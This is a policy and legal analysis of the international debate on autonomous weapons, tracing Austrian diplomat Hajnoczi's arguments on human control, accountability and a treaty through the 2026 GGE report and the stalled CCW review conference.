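Testing would help only to a limited extent. It takes about 300 consecutive tests without an error to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Tests done without dust, for example, don't show how often a weapon would err in dust.

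### The frigate and the robotic tank

Hajnoczi makes his charge in two versions, which lead to different legal results. One is against all weapons with autonomy in critical functions, and the other is only against those without meaningful human control. Austria's delegation had used much the same words as the broad version the year before, so that wording was deliberate.

Frank Sauer's two cases from the 2021 webinar show why the choice matters. On the broad version, both the frigate's combat system and the robotic tank's gun turret are unlawful by design, because both can select and attack targets by themselves. That is hard to believe of the frigate's system, which can clearly be used lawfully to shoot down missiles over an empty sea.

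The frigate's air-defence system can satisfy the narrower version of the argument. Lawand said that such weapons typically attack only objects with a very specific radar signature, trajectory and speed, and that crews tend to keep them away from civilian airspace and under constant supervision. That supervision may offer less protection than it seems to, because air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them, according to the ICRC's August report. If a missile is seconds away, people exercise most of their control through the limits they set beforehand.

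The turret fails the narrower version if it operates by itself in a city. Its possible targets include people, some of whom may be surrendering, and the street can change as it did in the market example. Sauer would accept the turret if a human controlled every step, but then it would no longer be an autonomous weapon. Requiring meaningful human control therefore has the same effect as banning weapons of this kind.

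Hajnoczi almost certainly meant the narrower version. If he thought all autonomy in critical functions was unlawful, he would have had no reason to quote the ICRC on making autonomous systems more predictable, or to ask states to settle the minimum human control acceptable in an autonomous weapon. The ICRC (2022) later turned the limits he quoted into recommended rules, such as restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature and to situations without civilians. The frigate would meet both restrictions, unlike the turret in a city, which would meet neither.

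### The American and Russian objections

Wall had spoken in Rio that morning, before Hajnoczi. She argued that a rule on human control confuses the means with the end, because the law aims at lawful attacks and control is only one way of achieving them. A person who presses a button because the machine recommends it has control but exercises no judgement. She added that less control is sometimes safer, and described an American system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. She also complained that almost every delegation at the GGE described human control differently.

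Estonia (2019) had similarly told the GGE that human control is "a practical means" of complying with the law and does not arise from any separate rule. At the 2021 webinar, Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identified the underlying disagreement as whether the law regulates only the effects of an attack or also the process of deciding on it. The answer determines what the law requires of humans. If only effects matter, a machine that reliably produced lawful attacks would satisfy the law. Hajnoczi assumed that process matters. The duties to verify targets and to cancel attacks support him, since they require people to act before any harm occurs, but they do not require people to act without a machine or at the last moment.

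Chang went further and argued that autonomy can improve compliance with IHL. Software can help commanders notice civilians they would have missed. Robots can scout ahead, so soldiers who come under fire have less need to shoot back at once. An automatic cannon that destroys incoming mortar rounds gives its users time to think before they retaliate.

These are real advantages, and Austria (2025) has since acknowledged that AI could help to protect civilians. But no machine in these examples decides to attack a person. The scouts and the software inform human decisions, and the cannon shoots at mortar rounds, so Hajnoczi could accept all of them. IPRAW, an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, made a related point when it asked states for examples of autonomy improving the selection of targets and not just accuracy, which is no help if the weapon aims at the wrong person.

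Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry, who opened the panel on which Hajnoczi spoke, said that existing law was sufficient and that there was no sign it needed adapting. He also objected that no working samples of autonomous weapons existed, so states would be regulating something they barely understood. But he agreed that human control is fundamental to predictable use, which is most of what Hajnoczi needed for his legal premise. Whether working samples existed depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. By the ICRC's definition, a study from Bruun's institute had already found 49.

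### How the weapons are used now

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that autonomous weapons are being used in current conflicts. Armed forces use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. This supports the narrower version of Hajnoczi's argument, because it suggests that militaries can limit autonomy when they choose to. But the ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces use these weapons, and warns that swarms and the use of AI in targeting could erode these limits further.

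In May 2025, Austria told the UN that people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much, so a human who is supposed to approve each target may just rubber-stamp the machine's choice. The Rio speech does not raise this concern. Austria wanted any new rules to prevent states from evading them through "nominal human input". Wall made a similar point in her remark about the button, but she was arguing against a rule on human control, while Austria wanted a stricter one.

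There seem to be no published error rates for autonomous weapons or AI targeting in combat, and armed forces have little reason to release them. Chang's claim that autonomy can spare civilians is therefore as hard to check as Hajnoczi's doubt that machines can tell who is surrendering. But the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so it is up to the army that wants to use the weapon to find out how often it is wrong.

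## Accountability, the threshold for using force, and the case for a treaty

Autonomous weapons raise the question of who is accountable when they hit the wrong people. Hajnoczi told the Rio meeting that legal obligations, responsibility and accountability "can by definition not be outsourced to machines". According to VCDNP, in 2021 he described responsibility and accountability as intrinsically human.

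Almost every government agrees that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which the GGE on LAWS adopted by consensus with Russia and the United States taking part, includes this among its possible guiding principles, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

Governments that disagree about a treaty can all accept that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, because this principle supports two opposite conclusions. Responsibility may stay with the people who built, bought and launched the weapon, so that someone can always be held responsible under existing law. Or those people may have been unable to foresee or prevent what the weapon did, in which case blaming them would be unfair and no one is left to hold responsible. The group's wording leaves room for both conclusions,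 because it requires people to retain responsibility, which would be unnecessary if they could not lose it.

Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala spoke of an accountability gap at the UN meeting of May 2025. Hajnoczi had not mentioned one when he spoke earlier in Rio.

### Who answers for the ambulance

Suppose an army sends a drone over a valley to find and destroy armoured vehicles. The operator sets the area and a 30-minute limit, as the manual requires. Low sun washes out the red cross on an ambulance, the drone's software misidentifies it as a troop carrier, and six people die. The law has difficulty dealing with a case like this.

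The operator has probably committed no crime. A war crime generally requires intent, and the operator intended to destroy armoured vehicles. Human Rights Watch adds that it is hard to hold operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. *Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published in 2015, argues that this doctrine does not fit. A drone cannot commit a crime, because it has no guilty mind, and in this case the operator has not committed one either, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

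But commanders also answer for their own decisions. If the same drone had hit two civilian vans at dusk the month before, and the commander had read the reports, launching it again at dusk would be reckless. International courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, but a military court could punish the commander for neglecting a duty. The accountability gap in this case depends on what the commander knew, and armies can keep commanders better informed by recording errors and passing the records on.

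The manufacturer is more likely to face a civil suit than a prosecution. But *Mind the Gap* points out that American law gives military contractors broad immunity, and that victims would have to prove a defect in complex software, often in a distant country's courts. If the manufacturer had warned the army about low sun, the army would be mostly at fault.

State responsibility is the best answer to the claim that nobody is responsible. A state must answer for what its armed forces do even if no individual soldier is guilty, and Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. The state could still argue that it took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. The families would also struggle to bring a claim, because national courts usually grant foreign states immunity and international courts need the state's consent. Even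 if the state paid, whoever made a bad decision might face no consequences.

Human error can also leave nobody guilty of a crime. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Investigators could still trace the mistake to particular people's decisions, whereas after the drone strike they might learn only that the software had mislabeled the ambulance.

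### Sparrow's argument and the gambling commander

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known philosophical account of the gap. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He found no such person when a weapon is truly autonomous. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the weapon's limits, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. No one can hold the machine responsible either, because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

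His argument is strongest against machines far more independent than the drone in the valley. He also passes over the officer's responsibility too quickly. Someone who fires a rifle into a street while blindfolded is to blame for the death that follows, even though they could not foresee who would die. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do takes a similar risk.

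In 2021 Hajnoczi objected that AI is a "black box". The better commanders understand this, the easier it is to blame them for using it, so the objection weakens another part of his case, the claim that nobody is *morally* responsible. It does less to establish legal responsibility, since a court may find that the officer took a terrible risk without intending to attack civilians.

The accountability argument works better as a demand about how armies organise themselves. They should ensure that someone knows enough about the weapon, and has enough control over it, to be blamed fairly, and they should keep records that let investigators identify that person. The 2018 report already called for a responsible chain of human command and control. A government that believes there is no accountability gap should have little reason to object, because it already thinks somebody is responsible.

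### Would fewer dead soldiers mean more wars?

Another common argument is that autonomous weapons make it easier to resort to force. Governments hesitate to attack partly because voters mind when their own soldiers die. If machines replace those soldiers, attacking carries less political risk for leaders, and they will do it more often.

The argument that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for using force appears neither in Hajnoczi's Rio speech nor in VCDNP's summary of his 2021 talk, so this report does not attribute it to him. Branka Marijan came close to making it when she warned about cheaper war at the panel he co-chaired in 2018. That year, the GGE on LAWS recorded that delegations, which it did not name, had raised "the lowering of the threshold for the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2024) also lists it among its concerns.

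Remotely piloted drones already spare soldiers, which weakens the claim that autonomy would lower the threshold for using force. Frank Sauer made this point about drones at the 2021 webinar, where he based the military case for autonomy on other advantages. A president who can order a strike by a pilot in Nevada already avoids most of the political risk. The long American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia may show that drones lower the threshold, although the United States might otherwise have sent crewed aircraft or commandos. Either way, the campaigns are evidence about the effect of fighting from a distance, and autonomy does little to increase that distance.

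Sometimes using unmanned aircraft even makes war less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it harder to call off the strike if a crew had died.

Autonomy does remove another limit, the number of trained people. If every drone needs a pilot, an army needs 1,000 pilots to fly 1,000 drones at once, but a handful of people could launch 1,000 autonomous ones. Alexander Kmentt (2026), who ran Austria's disarmament department before and after Hajnoczi, stressed in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that sellers will offer these weapons at relatively low prices and that they "will proliferate easily". He also warned of unintended engagements that escalate. This danger is different because it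 doesn't require any leader to choose war.

The threshold argument is therefore more convincing when it rests on cheap weapons in large numbers than when it rests on sparing soldiers' lives. Even then, it gives limited support to the treaty Hajnoczi wanted. A fleet of drones under full human control would satisfy his demand and still let a government attack without risking its troops. Someone who fears easy wars has reason to limit unmanned weapons generally, or to strengthen the UN Charter's rules on when states may use force.

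### Secret reviews and different readings of the law

In Rio, Hajnoczi argued for a treaty on the more modest ground that states read the existing rules differently and have no good way to settle the matter. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. He called these reviews critical, but said that Article 36 gives no clear legal standard of its own. Each state judges by its own reading of the law, and others usually see neither the result nor the reasoning because of military secrecy.

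Suppose two countries review the drone from the valley. One approves it because its use would be lawful over an empty desert, while the other rejects it because it cannot recognise an ambulance at dusk. Both have complied with Article 36, and neither publishes anything. Some military powers, including the United States, are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

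Networks of weapons make reviews harder still. The definition in the GGE's 2026 report allows an autonomous weapon system to consist of several weapons and other technologies that work together. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), compares this with earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the system, since the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the new wording could require an Article 36 review of sensors and software that merely *may* feed into an attack. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed. But if Sari is right that the combination can vary with the circumstances, reviewers cannot always know in advance what to review.

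Governments that oppose a treaty reply that IHL already applies in full. The 2018 report of the GGE on LAWS records the view that "no further legal measures were needed", and proposals for states to share information and good practice on weapon reviews. Their position has some merit, because states also disagree about how much civilian harm is proportionate when a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, yet few people want a separate treaty for every kind of bomb.

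Sharing reviews would reduce the secrecy Hajnoczi complained of, but it would not settle which standard states should apply. The disagreement about autonomous weapons is also more fundamental than the one about bombs, because it concerns whether a person must make the judgement at all. A treaty could settle that only if it set the minimum of human control Hajnoczi asked for, and he did not propose a specific minimum in Rio.

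### What the laser ban shows

His precedent was Protocol IV, the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It shows that states can agree on a specific ban even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already exist.

In other respects, the protocol on blinding lasers is a poor match for autonomous weapons. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these blind someone by accident. Autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons, and armies value it much more than they valued blinding the enemy. The protocol also prohibits only the use and transfer of the lasers, whereas Hajnoczi said that states must not even develop a weapon whose design is incompatible with the law.

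The CCW adopted this protocol, which Hajnoczi uses as a precedent, under the same consensus rule that he criticised in 2021 for allowing only the lowest common denominator. Consensus can work when the main military powers are willing to give up a weapon, but several of them were unwilling to give up autonomous weapons.

In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile tested that willingness by proposing a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ensure human control over the critical functions. The GGE's report that year listed the proposal as one option, alongside a political declaration and the view that states needed no new law. In Rio, Hajnoczi called a negotiating mandate the logical next step "for all who prefer to keep the issue in the CCW", implying that states could also take the issue to another forum.

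### Austria goes to the General Assembly

Austria later took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where states can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single government can block them. After 70 states backed a joint statement in 2022, Austria and a group of partners introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations, and the 2025 resolution urged the GGE to finish its work.

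Kmentt said that these resolutions "democratize" the discussion by including states that are not CCW members or cannot afford to attend meetings in Geneva. The Assembly can also take up peace and security, human rights and proliferation, which the GGE's focus on IHL leaves out. But its resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate.

Since 2023 the GGE in Geneva had worked under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The mandate did not promise that the instrument would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, likewise warned that no part of it had consensus until the whole did. By then support for going further had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states, including Austria, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the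 draft, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### The text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The need for human control and judgement is the central premise of Hajnoczi's Rio speech, and Russia and the United States have now accepted a version of it.

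They also insisted on cuts that removed much of what he had based on that premise. He had said that states must not develop weapons incompatible with the law by design, but the final text omits the references to design and development. It also omits the words "predictability" and "reliability", which he had called crucial, along with "explainability" and "traceability". It no longer refers to ethical considerations, and it covers only IHL instead of all international law.

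The loss of traceability matters most for accountability, because without records it may be impossible to find out why the drone mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier. Days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked states to keep traceability. She also wanted to keep a paragraph under which only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission, people could deactivate the weapon, and armies would limit the number of attacks.

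The definition is a mixed result for Hajnoczi. In August, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to narrow the draft's definition, which it called essential. The adopted version refers to attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", so a weapon built only to wound or disable people might now fall outside it. In Rio, Hajnoczi had questioned the value of a lethality test.

Still, Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of starting them. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 members, which would have been enough under majority voting.

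### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Belgium joined the proposal although the Campaign had listed it in 2018 among the opponents of any new law.

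*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal failed. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the mandate the GGE had just completed.

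Supporters then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

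The United States had also weakened the text, according to Løvold, but Russia's refusal decided the matter. Hajnoczi had complained of almost exactly this in 2021. The result is a small advance, since states are now to elaborate an instrument by 2028, whereas the previous mandate covered only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, ABC News reported. But states must agree on the instrument by consensus, so the governments that blocked negotiations can also block any text produced over the next two years.

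Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of AI, had said the same at Austria's 2024 Vienna conference, calling the CCW process "a dead end" and proposing the General Assembly instead. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* reports that most states at the conference, including Austria and Germany, favoured treaty negotiations.

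Hajnoczi knows that route well, because supporters of both the landmine and nuclear bans used it to avoid the consensus rule. They got strong treaties quickly, but Russia, the United States and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine convention. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set the clear minimum of human control he asked for, but at first it would probably not bind the countries that most want the weapons.
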